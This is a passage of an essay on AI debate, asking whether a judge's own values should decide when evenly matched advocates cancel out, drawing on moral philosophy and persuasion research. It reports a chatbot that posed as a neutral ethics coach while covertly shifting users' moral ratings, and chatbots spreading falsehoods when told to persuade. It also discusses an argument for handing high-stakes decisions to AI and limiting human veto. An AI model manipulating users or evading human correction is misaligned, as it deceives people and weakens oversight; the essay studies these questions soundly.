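The critic can also ask why anyone should trust the values that a fallback verdict rests on. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, examine arguments that challenge values by appealing to their evolutionary origins. They use an example based on one by the philosopher Richard Joyce. In it, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any grounds for holding it, because the pill would have produced it either way. Philosophers call this kind of discovery an undercutting defeater.

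In an evolutionary debunking argument, natural selection takes the place of the pill. The premises are that selection did much to shape some value and that selection doesn't track moral truth. The conclusion is that people who hold the value aren't justified in holding it. Some versions apply only to particular values. Dale and Saad cite Jaquet, who argues that people rank their own species above others because of tribal tendencies, and de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts selfish values but not universal benevolence.

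If Nora's weight of 0.1 for animal suffering comes from such a tendency, which helped her ancestors cooperate with each other, then her strong feeling that hens don't matter much is poor evidence that they don't. This argument makes her less entitled to be sure, but it can't reverse her verdict, because it doesn't show that 0.1 is wrong or supply a better number. If she thought every weight between 0 and 0.5 was equally likely to be right, and kept the other two weights in proportion, the ban would come out ahead slightly more than half the time, and her fallback verdict would depend on a number she had no particular reason to believe.

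Debunking could also affect who gets to judge. Dale and Saad suggest that a procedure for choosing an AI system's values might leave out some people's preferences if beliefs about insiders and outsiders had thoroughly shaped those preferences and an argument debunked the beliefs. On that principle, the merchant could be excluded as a judge. They make a similar point about digital minds (minds that run on computers). People may be biased against them only because our ancestors never had any to cooperate with.

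These arguments are extremely controversial, as Dale and Saad acknowledge, and they are hard to limit to prejudices. An AI system that learned to distrust tribal feeling might also reject the belief that friends and family matter. The most ambitious versions target all moral values at once, which doesn't help the critic, because they would discredit whatever values Nora reached by reflection along with the ones she has now. The arguments also have less force if moral facts depend on people's attitudes, as etiquette does. Nobody thinks it a problem for etiquette that different ancestors would have left us with different table manners.

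Dale and Saad themselves would rather build AI systems that change their values too little in response to debunking arguments than too much, provided that people can correct the systems later. A bad response to these arguments could make a safe system dangerous, and a good response wouldn't fix one that was already dangerous. A defender of fallback verdicts could make a similar argument about judges.

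### Present values made permanent

One wrong verdict on cage farming does limited harm if the city can vote again. The stakes are higher under lock-in, when present values become so fixed in institutions or AI systems that they are very hard to correct later. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog, then a visiting scholar at the research organization Forethought, argues that locking in something close to current values would probably lose almost all the value the future could have.

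He distinguishes three kinds of world. An optimal world uses its resources according to the right set of values. A compromise world uses them according to a bargain among reasonable moral views. An unguided world follows no particular set of moral values and is more like the present one. He guesses that a compromise world has less than 10% of the value of an optimal world, and an unguided world less than 10% of the value of a compromise world. Together, these guesses imply that an unguided world has less than 1% of the value of an optimal one. He expects an unguided world if humans stay in charge.

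The essay gives reasons for large gaps but no calculation behind either figure. One reason comes from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people. Totalists add up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theorists count an extra life as an improvement only if it goes better than some set level. If the way to maximize total welfare is to create huge numbers of lives only just worth living, critical-level theorists might regard the totalists' ideal world as actively bad. Another reason is neglect. Almost all beings that can suffer are wild animals, and according to the essay, most people have never considered whether these animals' suffering matters, which is different from deciding that it doesn't.

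He imagines past societies consulting AI systems about their biggest decisions. He thinks the advice would have corrected some of their worst errors but left many catastrophic ones in place, and he expects the same for us. The merchant's 0.3 is an example of how such an error could survive.

A fallback verdict is still far from lock-in, because the next judge may have other values and Parliament can reopen the question. But an AI system trained on the merchant's verdicts could keep giving his answers to new questions long after his death.

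We also can't count on later judges to correct a prejudice. The historian Christopher Brown, in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, says that people questioned slavery in many civilizations, but that no moral campaign against it lasted or succeeded until the British one of the 1700s. If abolition had been bound to happen, several societies should have arrived at it independently. The centuries after the British campaign are weak evidence either way, because once it had spread across the world, no other society could abolish slavery independently. But the thousands of years before it suggest that a prejudice can survive for a very long time even without AI to preserve it.

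Bentham's Bulldog wants to go beyond better debates and eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AI systems that reflect on morality, once people have tested them and established that they are aligned. He compares a human veto over such a system to letting a beginner overrule Magnus Carlsen's chess moves. Winning shows who is better at chess, and he recognizes that ethics doesn't seem verifiable in the same way, though he is fairly hopeful that people can build AI systems that are good at it. He also grants that most people care mainly about what happens on and around Earth, and suggests that humans could keep the solar system while reflective AI systems decide about the rest. Someone who cares mostly about Earth could accept his percentages without feeling that she had lost 99% of anything she wanted.

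### Advisors that question the user

Philosophers have debated a narrower version of this question about artificial moral advisors, which take a user's principles and work out what follows from them. Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, object that such a system never encourages a user to question the values she has entered. She could change them at any time, but people seldom like changing their moral values, and they may like it even less when a reliable machine has been basing its advice on them. *Rage against the authority machines* adds that such an advisor works only for people who already have the right values.

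Giubilini and colleagues argue that such advisors are too static because a person's choices help to form her values. They describe an environmentalist whose family lives a flight away. She may not know how much each commitment matters to her until she decides whether to visit, and the decision may itself change how much each one matters. Advice based on the values she entered last year would not reflect this. A debate judge has less of this problem because nobody records the weight she gives each value in advance, and she can revise those weights as she listens. The objection applies to her only if the advocates' arguments cancel each other out and her weights stay the same.

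Lara and Deckers's own proposal is a Socratic assistant with no predefined values. The user answers a moral problem first, and the assistant then questions her answer and explains what the main ethical theories imply about the issue. It might ask why she justifies one act by the happiness of everyone affected and another by a principle of respect that ignores happiness. It could also warn her that she has slept badly or gone too long without eating.

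This would challenge the merchant more than an advisor that simply applied his principles. If his low opinion of Africans rested on false beliefs about their abilities, the assistant could say so. But it is also meant to warn users when they depart far from common sense, so that they think more carefully, and in much of the world in 1800 it would have given that warning to the abolitionist.

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, present a prototype called CONSIDER, which goes beyond asking questions and confronts the user with a coherent opposing view. They draw on John Stuart Mill, who argued that an opposing view may be true, may contain part of the truth, or may at least make people understand their own view better, and that beliefs left unchallenged become "dead dogma". The prototype is meant to help users become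 clearer about their values, whether or not they change them. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues note that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on a scale about immigration may have reconsidered, or may just be tired or deferring to the machine. A critic of fallback verdicts should take the same care, because if the merchant switched sides after a debate, that wouldn't prove he had examined anything.

Questions can also be used to manipulate people. The chatbot in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* used them to shift people's ratings while posing as a neutral ethics coach, and to anyone talking to it, it would have looked a lot like a Socratic assistant. When someone rated an act exactly in the middle of the scale, the chatbot was instructed to push them in a random direction.

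### Who says it is a prejudice?

Defenders of fallback verdicts reply that the critic needs some standard to call the merchant's weight a prejudice, and that she may simply be using her own values. People in 2026 find his weights monstrous, and he would probably have thought the same of some of theirs.

To avoid begging the question, Anderson (2023) proposes in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* that we judge a change in values by how it came about. If people changed their values because they learned something, that is a reason to think the change was progress. She names two such processes, reducing bias and "experiments in living", in which people try a different way of life and see how it goes. A merchant who expects the sugar islands to collapse without slavery could look at what happens when one island frees its slaves.

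The definition of prejudice used here also depends on the process, since a value counts as a prejudice only if the judge would give it up under conditions he accepts as fair. If the merchant examined his weights under such conditions and kept them, they wouldn't count as a prejudice, however cruel they were. The critic would have to say that the merchant was simply wrong, which assumes that values can be mistaken regardless of what the person holding them would accept.

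The other reply is that if a judge with doubts wants correction, that wish is already one of her values, so a system aligned with her values should act on it. Irving and Askell's allowance for correction by reflection fits this reply. Dale and Saad observe that people may prefer their AI systems to take debunking arguments into account. Bentham's Bulldog thinks most people would oppose fixing today's values permanently, even if they expect to disagree with some of their descendants. If this reply is right, the critic and the defender want the same thing for a judge with doubts.

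But wanting correction doesn't produce it. Nora's total includes prices, jobs and hens, but not her wish for better weights. She could ask for a second debate on how much a hen's suffering ought to count, but if the advocates cancel each other out there too, her present opinion about the right weight will decide it. Her wish helps only if the better reasons can still influence her when the manipulation cancels. The reply also doesn't address the merchant, who is content with his values and never asked anyone to correct them.

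## Whether the values that count are those held now or those held after reflection

If a judge wants better values, "her values" could mean the ones she has now or the ones she would have after thinking them over. Irving and Askell's *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* refers to both when it defines human values as, roughly, whatever causes people to choose one option over another, "suitably corrected by reflection."

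A defender of fallback verdicts can point to the first half of the definition. Nora chooses as she does partly because she gives little weight to animal suffering, and the debate has already corrected her mistakes about prices, jobs and hens. A critic can point to the second half, because nobody has corrected the weight itself.

Much depends on what "suitably" means. Irving and Askell describe a person who has been shown her biases in a way that helps her avoid them, has all the knowledge in the world, and can think for as long as she likes. Alignment could then mean giving the answer she would reach. They call this reflective equilibrium and offer debate as a way to approximate it, but they doubt that the idea is well defined for humans. They cite Sugden's remark that a human isn't a perfectly rational being inside an error-prone psychological shell. If he is right, removing Nora's errors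 may not reveal a complete set of values.

### How reflective equilibrium works

The term comes from the philosopher John Rawls, who was looking for principles of justice that people could accept on reflection. *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls, 1999; first published in 1971) starts from "considered judgments", the moral judgments people make when the usual excuses for error don't apply. Rawls sets aside judgments that a person makes hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain from the answer. Nora's view that cages are acceptable might fail this test because she buys eggs every week, but the same test would disqualify nearly everyone who eats eggs.

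Rawls treats the firmest of these judgments, such as that religious intolerance and racial discrimination are unjust, as provisional fixed points. People are much less sure how a society should distribute wealth, and there they may want a principle to guide them. So they look for principles that would produce the firm judgments, and see what else follows from them. When a principle conflicts with a judgment, a person can revise either one, even a fixed point, and she keeps revising until they agree. Rawls calls the result an equilibrium because her principles and judgments match, and reflective because she knows which principles her judgments follow from. A new case or argument could still upset it.

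Suppose Nora is sure that it is wrong to kick a stray dog for fun, but thinks it is fine to cage hens for cheap eggs. She tries the principle that nobody should make an animal suffer badly without a serious reason. This explains her judgment about the dog, but it rules out the cages unless a lower price counts as a serious reason. She could change her mind about the cages, or she could limit the principle to pets, but then it wouldn't cover the stray. Limiting it to dogs and cats would fit both her judgments, though she may wonder what justifies leaving out hens.

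Nora could stop there, with views that are consistent and almost unchanged. Rawls later called this narrow reflective equilibrium, in which a person considers only principles that roughly match her existing judgments and smooths out irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, she considers every principle she could plausibly come to accept and all the relevant philosophical arguments, and her views may change radically. Rawls thought moral philosophy should aim for the wide kind, but he doubted anyone could reach it and settled for comparing his own theory with the main alternatives.

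Even narrow reflective equilibrium can lead people to views they didn't expect to hold. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* gives the example of rationing medical treatment by age. Many people first think this is as bad as rationing by race. Then they notice that everyone ages but people don't change race, so a rule that treats the old and the young differently, applied over whole lifetimes, need not leave one person worse off than another. Some of them come to accept age rationing under certain conditions, though they would never accept rationing by race.

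A defender of fallback verdicts can welcome changes like these, because they come from judgments the person already had. The critic wants Nora to have the chance to change more.

### Does reflection only tidy up prejudices?

The narrow method looks worse when the judge is the Bristol merchant. He might find that one principle, that the state must protect lawful property, accounts for most of his opinions about the slave trade. He would then have the same opinions and a better-organized defence of them. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* describes how principles found this way also extend a person's judgments into areas where he had no confidence before, so the merchant might become sure of things he used to doubt.

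The philosophers Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare objected to reflective equilibrium that making beliefs coherent doesn't give them credibility if they had none to begin with, since a coherent fiction is still a fiction. Feeling certain of them doesn't give them credibility either. The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites Kelly and McGrath's example of a person who judges that killing at random is morally required. If he is calm, well informed and confident, his judgment passes Rawls's tests, because they concern the conditions under which he judges and not what he concludes.

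The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer also rejects the comparison between moral judgments and scientific data that he finds in Rawls. In *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005), he argues that scientists have to explain observations of a world outside themselves, and can't discard awkward ones without some account of the error. The purpose of a moral theory is to guide what people do, so the best theory available could conflict with all their intuitions. People may think as they do about euthanasia, for example, because Christianity dominated their society for nearly 2,000 years, even if they no longer believe in it.

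Defenders reply that these objections apply mainly to the narrow method. Under the wide one, the merchant would have to consider where his opinions came from, what the abolitionists say, and what is known about the people he trades in. Norman Daniels, who did much to develop the wide method, added a condition that would make this requirement harder to evade. A background theory gives a moral principle extra support only if the person has grounds for the theory besides the judgments that already support the principle. If the merchant believes that Africans are fit only for labour because he is certain that slavery is acceptable, he can't use that belief to defend slavery.

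Singer accepts that a method wide enough to let people reject all their ordinary moral beliefs is not conservative. But he objects that such a method is no longer distinctive, since it allows almost any way of arguing about ethics. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon largely agrees, but thinks this problem is less serious than it seems. People using the method still may not treat any class of moral beliefs as justified in advance, or exclude any class of considered judgments from the start.

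Brandt proposed setting aside moral intuitions and building instead on desires that had survived criticism by facts and logic alone. Defenders of reflective equilibrium answer that the merchant's society shaped his desires as well as his moral judgments. He could know every fact about the sugar trade, reason about it perfectly, and still want the profits more than he wanted anything for the people who cut the cane.

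Wide reflection may also leave some biases in place. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) found that the order and framing of moral cases affected professional philosophers' judgments, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced these effects. Someone who knows about this can take precautions, such as going through the cases in several orders. But if the order can affect professional philosophers' judgments, it can probably affect a judge's too.

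The charge that reflection only tidies up prejudice is therefore a good objection to a judge who stops at narrow equilibrium. It is a weaker objection to the wide method, which allows any argument that might expose a prejudice. But because the wide method is so open, it doesn't specify what the merchant will conclude after he has considered everything.

### What a fully informed person would want

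Another definition of reflected values is what a person would want if she knew enough. Brandt counted a desire as rational if it survived "cognitive psychotherapy", his term for exposing desires, repeatedly and vividly, to all the relevant facts. Peter Railton proposed in 1986 that a person's good is what a fully and vividly informed version of himself, free of errors in reasoning, would want his actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a miserable traveller who craves milk without realizing that he is dehydrated. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, which would do him more good.

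Railton's wording matters because the informed self and the actual self have different needs. Someone who knows everything doesn't need a map, but can still want their ignorant self to carry one. Unlike Firth's ideal observer theory, both accounts give each person their own standard.

Brandt and Railton asked what is good for the person herself, whereas Nora is deciding about other people's jobs and animals' lives. But a critic of fallback verdicts could borrow their idea and argue that the right weight for animal suffering is the one a fully informed Nora would want her to use.

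David Velleman objected in 1988 that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how she pictures them. Nora could learn how caged hens live from a table of injury rates, a film, or a story told from the hen's point of view. Even if all three contained the same facts, they might leave her with different desires, and requiring her to be fully informed doesn't determine which one to use.

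David Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) doubted that one person could take in everything she would need to know to compare several ways of living. She would need to know what each is like to live, and a description may not be enough. If she tried them in turn, the earlier ones would affect how she experienced the later ones. Sobel's example is an Amish life led by someone who doesn't know what else the world offers. A person who has already lived in other ways can't experience that life as he does. Rosati added that anyone who could appreciate every possible life would be so different from the original person that it is unclear why her preferences should carry any authority.

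In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) illustrates this worry by imagining "galaxy Joe", a descendant of his own mind with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of tiny mirrored machines that bounce light around in complicated patterns. He can't explain the appeal, except to say that it is a bit like happiness, and he warns that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith doesn't know whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has simply become an alien.

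Carlsmith also argues that full information solves fewer problems than people expect. It would help Alfred, who wants his puppy to be happy and doesn't know that it is a robot with no feelings. But Harriet takes pleasure in the thought of a co-worker's suffering and wishes she didn't, and more information doesn't obviously help her. She may already know all the relevant facts and still have to decide which desire should take priority. Carlsmith reasons that if a person can't work out what to want for its own sake from a few facts, they can't work it out from all the facts either.

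### Fair procedures that end in different places

For a long time, Carlsmith's best guess about ethics was that what is valuable for a person depends on what an idealized version of her would value. He begins to question this by contrasting people with an imaginary robot whose programmers wrote its goal, making paperclips, into its code. Engineers could make the robot smarter and then check that it still had the same goal. Human values are much messier, and reflection is supposed to make them consistent. On the view Carlsmith is questioning, a person's true values are whatever the right kind of reflection produces, so nobody can identify the right kind by checking whether it preserved her true values.

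This would matter less if every reasonable kind of reflection led to the same values. But people's values often depend on whom they happen to meet and what they read first, and Carlsmith suspects that idealized reflection might have the same problem. Suppose Nora spends a year thinking about the cage ban. If she visits the farms first and then the families who struggle to afford food, she gives animal suffering a weight of 0.3. If she visits the families first, she gives it 0.2. The ban's total is about +0.7 with the first weight and about −0.4 with the second, keeping the other two weights in their old proportion and using the facts as the debate corrected them. The order of her visits therefore decides whether she supports the ban, even though neither order involves a lie or a mistake in logic.

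One way to choose between methods of reflection is to distrust any influence that would have worked whatever its message. This would count against an advocate who could talk Nora into either side of any question. But Carlsmith notes that people who love their home towns would have loved a different town if they had grown up there, and few of them regard this as brainwashing. A message's content can also make it suspicious. Carlsmith imagines a novel, free of falsehoods and logical errors, that regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who knows this has to decide whether reading it would be part of reflecting properly. The altruist would say yes after reading it, but that doesn't settle what to decide beforehand.

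Another suggestion is to borrow standards from science. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, recommends wide reflective equilibrium as a framework for aligning language models. He answers the objection that it can have several end points by saying that people could compare them as scientists compare theories, by their scope, simplicity and fit with the evidence. Carlsmith questions the appeal to simplicity, which may be a virtue in physics because the truth about the physical world tends to be simple. If there is no independent truth about value, he can't see why simplicity should be a virtue in a set of values, unless the person already cares about it.

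The remaining option is for Nora to rely on her own attitudes and use whichever method of reflection she trusts most. But then her present attitudes help determine the result, which is a problem for a critic who hoped that reflection would free her from her present values.

The critic can reasonably reply that the methods may not have to agree completely. Carlsmith himself thinks that very few of his possible idealized selves would devote their lives to eating bricks, so he can treat that as a mistake without knowing which of those selves to trust. Similarly, if every method Nora could accept put her weight for animal suffering somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6, all of them would favour the ban, and it wouldn't matter which she chose. Nobody knows how often methods agree closely enough to give the same verdict. Rawls wondered whether the judgments people start with, or the route they take, affect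 where they end up, but he set the question aside as far beyond our reach. Irving and Askell expect some disagreements to persist even in reflective equilibrium.

### Huckleberry Finn's two sets of values

So far, present values have mostly been treated as suspect and reflection as a possible way to correct them. Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, discusses a case that complicates this. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a Missouri boy, travels down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. As they near the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because he thinks he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. He sets off in a canoe to turn Jim in, and Jim calls after him that Huck is the best friend he has ever had. When two men hunting for runaways ask whether the man on the raft is black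 or white, Huck tells them the man is white.

Bennett points out that Huck has arguments only for turning Jim in. Huck doesn't do it because he can't overcome his feeling for his friend, and he concludes that he was too weak to do the right thing.

Suppose Huck is judging a debate on whether to turn Jim in, and the two sides are equally persuasive. His prior includes both the principles he learned in Missouri and his sympathy for Jim. Jim goes back to slavery if the verdict follows the principles Huck would give when asked, but goes free if it follows whatever actually makes Huck choose, as in the first half of Irving and Askell's definition. So letting the judge's own values decide can mean either of two opposite verdicts, even before anyone asks him to reflect.

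Reflection might then make things worse. When Huck hears Jim's plan to steal his own children out of slavery, he blames himself for not having thought about what he was doing, and the more he thinks, the surer he is that he should give Jim up. Rawls's tests would also count against Huck's sympathy, because he is upset and hesitating when he feels it, and Bennett treats it as a feeling rather than a judgment. If Huck made his views consistent, he might well keep the principles and dismiss the sympathy as a weakness.

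The Stanford entry describes a similar danger for a person with far-right commitments who is faintly drawn to equality. If he discards every judgment he isn't confident about, he may lose the ones most likely to improve him. Wide reflection could help Huck more, since somebody could suggest to him that nobody can own a person, so helping Jim isn't theft. Bennett says Huck never comes close to this thought.

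Whether Huck's principles or his sympathy reflect his real values depends on what he would accept as a fair examination of them. If he thought it meant listening calmly to the most respectable people in town, he might give up the sympathy. He would find that his principles were the prejudice only if he examined them in some other way, such as by asking Jim.

A rule that feelings should always override principles wouldn't work either. Bennett describes a sick child who clings to his mother and screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. Out of sympathy she wants to hold on to him, but she should act on her principles and hand him over. The opposite case is Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps and described the murder of the Jews as a burden that his men had to bear while remaining decent. Bennett thinks Himmler felt some sympathy but acted on his principles instead.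 Since Himmler should have followed his sympathy and the mother shouldn't follow hers, we can't identify the prejudice by checking which side is a feeling. Bennett doesn't claim to have a neutral test. He writes that by a bad morality he can only mean one whose principles he deeply disapproves of.

He advises letting sympathies put pressure on principles without giving those sympathies what he calls a blank cheque. The poet Wilfred Owen went into the First World War as an enthusiastic soldier, and what he saw and felt there made him something close to a pacifist. Huck never revises his principles like this. He can't imagine any morality except the one he learned, so after saving Jim he decides to give up on morality and do whatever comes handiest.

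Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, argues that a careful reading of the novel doesn't support the lessons Bennett draws from it. He may be right about Twain's Huck, but the difficulty for debate remains as long as a judge could be like Bennett's Huck, and plenty of people have feelings that are better than their principles.

### Where the standard comes from

Bennett can't coherently call his own morality bad, but he is sure it could be better, meaning that it could change in ways he would later be glad of. A bad process could pass this test of progress too. Carlsmith points out that someone who brainwashed a person into caring only about paperclips could also make her see the brainwashing as the moment she realized what matters.

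Nora could instead require approval beforehand, accepting only changes that come from a process she trusts now. That protects her from brainwashing, but it also lets the merchant refuse any process that might remove his prejudices. She could have a second process check the first, but then she would need a reason to trust the second. Carlsmith imagines ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years, with another ten checking every step. He then asks why not have a hundred copies, or a further set of checkers, and finds no natural place to stop.

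Reflective equilibrium has the same feature. According to the *Reflective Equilibrium* entry on Encyclopedia.com, a person who finds a conflict among her beliefs must decide what to revise by what seems to her, after thorough reflection, most likely to be true. So Nora provides both the judgments that reflection starts from and the standard for improving them. If that standard is biased, she may still approve of its results, because she judges them by the same standard.

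People often try to stop the regress by giving priority to wishes about how to change. Harriet's pleasure in her co-worker's suffering is a first-order desire, one about something in the world, while her wish to be rid of it is a desire about her own desires. Carlsmith asks why the wish should win, obvious as that seems, when both are just desires and both are hers. Huck has a wish of the same kind. He wishes he were strong enough to do what he thinks is right, which means he wishes his sympathy for Jim had less power over him. A rule that such wishes always come first would therefore remove Huck's kindness as well as Harriet's malice.

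The regress helps the defender of fallback verdicts, because any improvement to a judge's values must rely on something she already accepts. Even the merchant's correction would have to start from something he cares about, or somebody would just be replacing his values with their own. But the regress also helps the critic. If Nora's doubts, sympathies and wishes to change are as much hers as the 0.1 she gives to animal suffering, then a verdict that uses only the 0.1 leaves out a good part of what she values. The defender needs a reason to give the weights priority over the doubts, beyond the fact that the weights are hers.

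Carlsmith concludes that a person can't discover the answer by working out what some ideal version of herself would say. At some point she has to decide whom to become, and she could reject her idealized self even if every procedure led to the same one. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealized self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to ignore that self.

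A commenter on the essay suggests a more modest approach, in which a person proceeds by small steps, each of which she trusts to leave her better able to choose the next. The commenter expects this to fix the most obvious problems first and then run into the same hard choices. The approach would suit Nora, who could start by visiting the farms and the families in both orders to see whether her answer changes. The merchant could use it too, but only if he already had some doubt or sympathy that gave him a reason to take the first step.

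## Whether evenly matched arguments leave the judge's values in charge

Defenders and critics of fallback verdicts disagree about whether a judge's own values should settle a moral debate, but they agree that those values do settle it when the two advocates are equally persuasive. That is partly an empirical claim, and it could be wrong. The judge might instead follow whichever advocate was slightly better, or the debate might change her values.

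### Hearing both sides of a political question

Political scientists studied a similar problem long before anyone proposed AI debate. They asked how far politicians and journalists can change public opinion by framing an issue, which means drawing attention to one consideration rather than another. In *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, Sniderman and Theriault (2004) asked people whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. About 85% said yes when the question mentioned the importance of free speech, but only about 45% did when it mentioned the risk of violence.

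Sniderman and Theriault pointed out that in real politics people usually hear from both sides, so they also gave some people both frames at once. These people tended to choose the side that fitted their existing principles. The same thing happened with government spending on the poor, where one frame was the chance for poor people to get ahead and the other was higher taxes. Public opinion therefore seems harder to manipulate than the figures for single frames suggest.

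This supports the view that a balanced debate leaves the judge's values in charge, and it suggests how that might happen. Someone who cares about both free speech and public order may think of only one if the question mentions only one. If both are mentioned, she can decide which matters more to her. She is then applying her values to the considerations in front of her, as Ruth did with the corrected facts about cage farming, and not just returning to an earlier opinion.

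However, Sniderman and Theriault's opposing frames were both strong. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested a wider range of contests. They tested adults and college students on an extremist rally and on a proposal to manage urban growth. First they had other people rate how persuasive various frames were. For the growth proposal, protecting open space was a strong frame in favour, and the economic cost was a strong frame against. The claim that voters don't know enough to decide such things was a weak frame against. Participants then saw one frame, or two opposing frames of equal or unequal strength, and some saw the same frame more than once.

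When participants saw two strong opposing frames, the frames largely cancelled out, and participants' opinions stayed close to those of people who had seen neither. When they saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved toward the strong one, even if they saw the weak one twice. So competition let people's own values decide their opinions when the frames were about equally strong, but otherwise the stronger frame mostly determined them.

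"Strong" here only means that people found the frame persuasive. In *Framing Theory*, a review from the same year, Chong and Druckman warned against confusing strong frames with better arguments. A strong frame may rest on exaggeration or lies that play on people's fears. So in a debate about cages, the more persuasive advocate may not have the better reasons.

Timing also affects whether equally strong arguments cancel out. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman found that when days or weeks separated two opposing messages, most people gave too much weight to the more recent one because the effect of the first had faded. People who had thought hard about the first message were more likely to stick with it. Their *Counterframing Effects* (2013) found that the success of a reply to a frame that has already swayed people depends on how firm their opinions are by the time they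 hear it. When equally strong messages arrive far apart, either one can therefore end up with too much influence. An organizer can avoid most of this problem by holding the whole debate in one sitting.

### How close the match has to be

The framing experiments used ordinary political arguments, which don't make people practically certain of anything. Advocates far more persuasive than any person would have much stronger effects on the judge, and the log-odds model suggests that these opposing effects would cancel less reliably.

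The judge who starts at 70% in favour of the ban has log-odds of 0.85. If the advocate for the ban raises her log-odds by 3, the opponent must lower them by more than 3.85 to bring her below 50%, which is 28% more. If the advocate raises them by 30, the opponent must lower them by more than 30.85, which is less than 3% more. The percentage advantage needed to reverse the verdict is 0.85 divided by the size of the advocate's push, so it shrinks as the advocates improve.

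Suppose the two advocates are equally good on average, but each push varies independently from one debate to the next with a standard deviation of 10%, perhaps because an advocate thinks of a better example one day than another. The last column below gives the chance that the judge, who starts in favour of the ban, ends up against it.

| Average push on each side | Advantage needed to reverse the verdict | Chance of reversal with 10% variation |
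|---|---|---|
| 3 | 28% | 2% |
| 10 | 8.5% | 27% |
| 30 | 2.8% | 42% |
| 100 | 0.85% | 48% |

The judge's prior nearly always decides with pushes of 3, but with pushes of 30 the verdict is not much better than a coin toss, even though the advocates are just as evenly matched. You couldn't distinguish the two cases by a win rate of 0.5, because over many questions, with the advocates swapping sides, each would win about half the time whether the judge's values or luck decided the debates.

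This weakens the argument that fallback verdicts protect people from powerful persuasion, because the protection works fairly well against ordinary advocates but less well as advocates become more dangerous. It also weakens the critic's complaint that the debate only repeats the judge's prejudices, because a verdict that amounts to a coin toss doesn't reflect them.

The numbers come from a model, and nobody has measured a push of 30 on a person. A judge might also protect herself by discounting everything she hears. If she counts each argument at a tenth of its apparent strength, pushes of 30 become pushes of 3, and the advantage needed rises back to 28%. But she would then discount good reasons just as heavily, and Ruth might never have accepted that she was wrong about jobs.

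Discounting may also be harder than it sounds. In one experiment in Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, people first asked an AI system for advice on other matters and received either sensible answers or poor, rambling ones. Those who received poor answers trusted the system much less and said they were less willing to follow it. But when it then advised them on a moral dilemma, they moved about as far towards its advice as the others did.

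### Whether AI advocates are that evenly matched

Most studies of AI persuasion measure the effect of one side at a time, but they give some idea of how easily two sides could be unevenly matched. The AI systems that beat elite debaters in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did. Of the people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the groups of humans.

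Much of this advantage came from volume. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI systems averaged 294 words and began replying in under a second. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, the debaters were still 4.1 points behind. But when the researchers restricted the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

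An advocate allowed more words or time could therefore have a substantial advantage over an equally skilled opponent. Organizers can control these limits, and they can also tighten them to weaken both advocates. Kenton and colleagues weakened one side this way when they capped the length of critiques. If shorter statements push the judge less, the model implies that they also make the judge's prior harder to overturn.

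Differences in instructions and training are harder to control. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues in which nearly 77,000 people discussed 707 political issues with 19 language models. Training a model specifically for persuasion made it up to 50% more effective. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, a basic instruction to be persuasive moved people by about 8.3 points, and telling the model to provide plenty of facts and evidence was 27% more effective. That is close to the 28% needed to reverse the verdict in the example with pushes of 3. The comparison is loose, since points on an opinion scale are not log-odds, but it suggests that different instructions could be enough to decide a debate.

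The same instruction to provide facts reduced the accuracy of one model, GPT-4o, from roughly 80% to 60%. An opponent in a debate might have exposed some of the false claims, but these participants didn't hear one.

Chatbots with the same instructions can have unequal effects. In a study that Lin and colleagues published in *Nature* in December 2025, more than 2,300 Americans each talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 presidential election. Press accounts of the results conflict. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026), a Cornell University release, reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. Science News reports a larger effect for the pro-Trump chatbot, at almost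 4 points compared with about 2.3 for the pro-Harris one. Cornell was one of the institutions behind the study, which is some reason to prefer its figures. In both accounts, one chatbot had more than one and a half times the effect of the other.

The difference between the two figures can't be treated as the result of a debate. The chatbots talked to different people, so one group of voters may have been harder to move. One candidate may also have had the better case, and a debate should then favour that candidate. Or one side may have used more false claims. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims in all three countries studied, despite instructions to stick to facts. Any of these could explain the difference even if the two chatbots were equally skilled.

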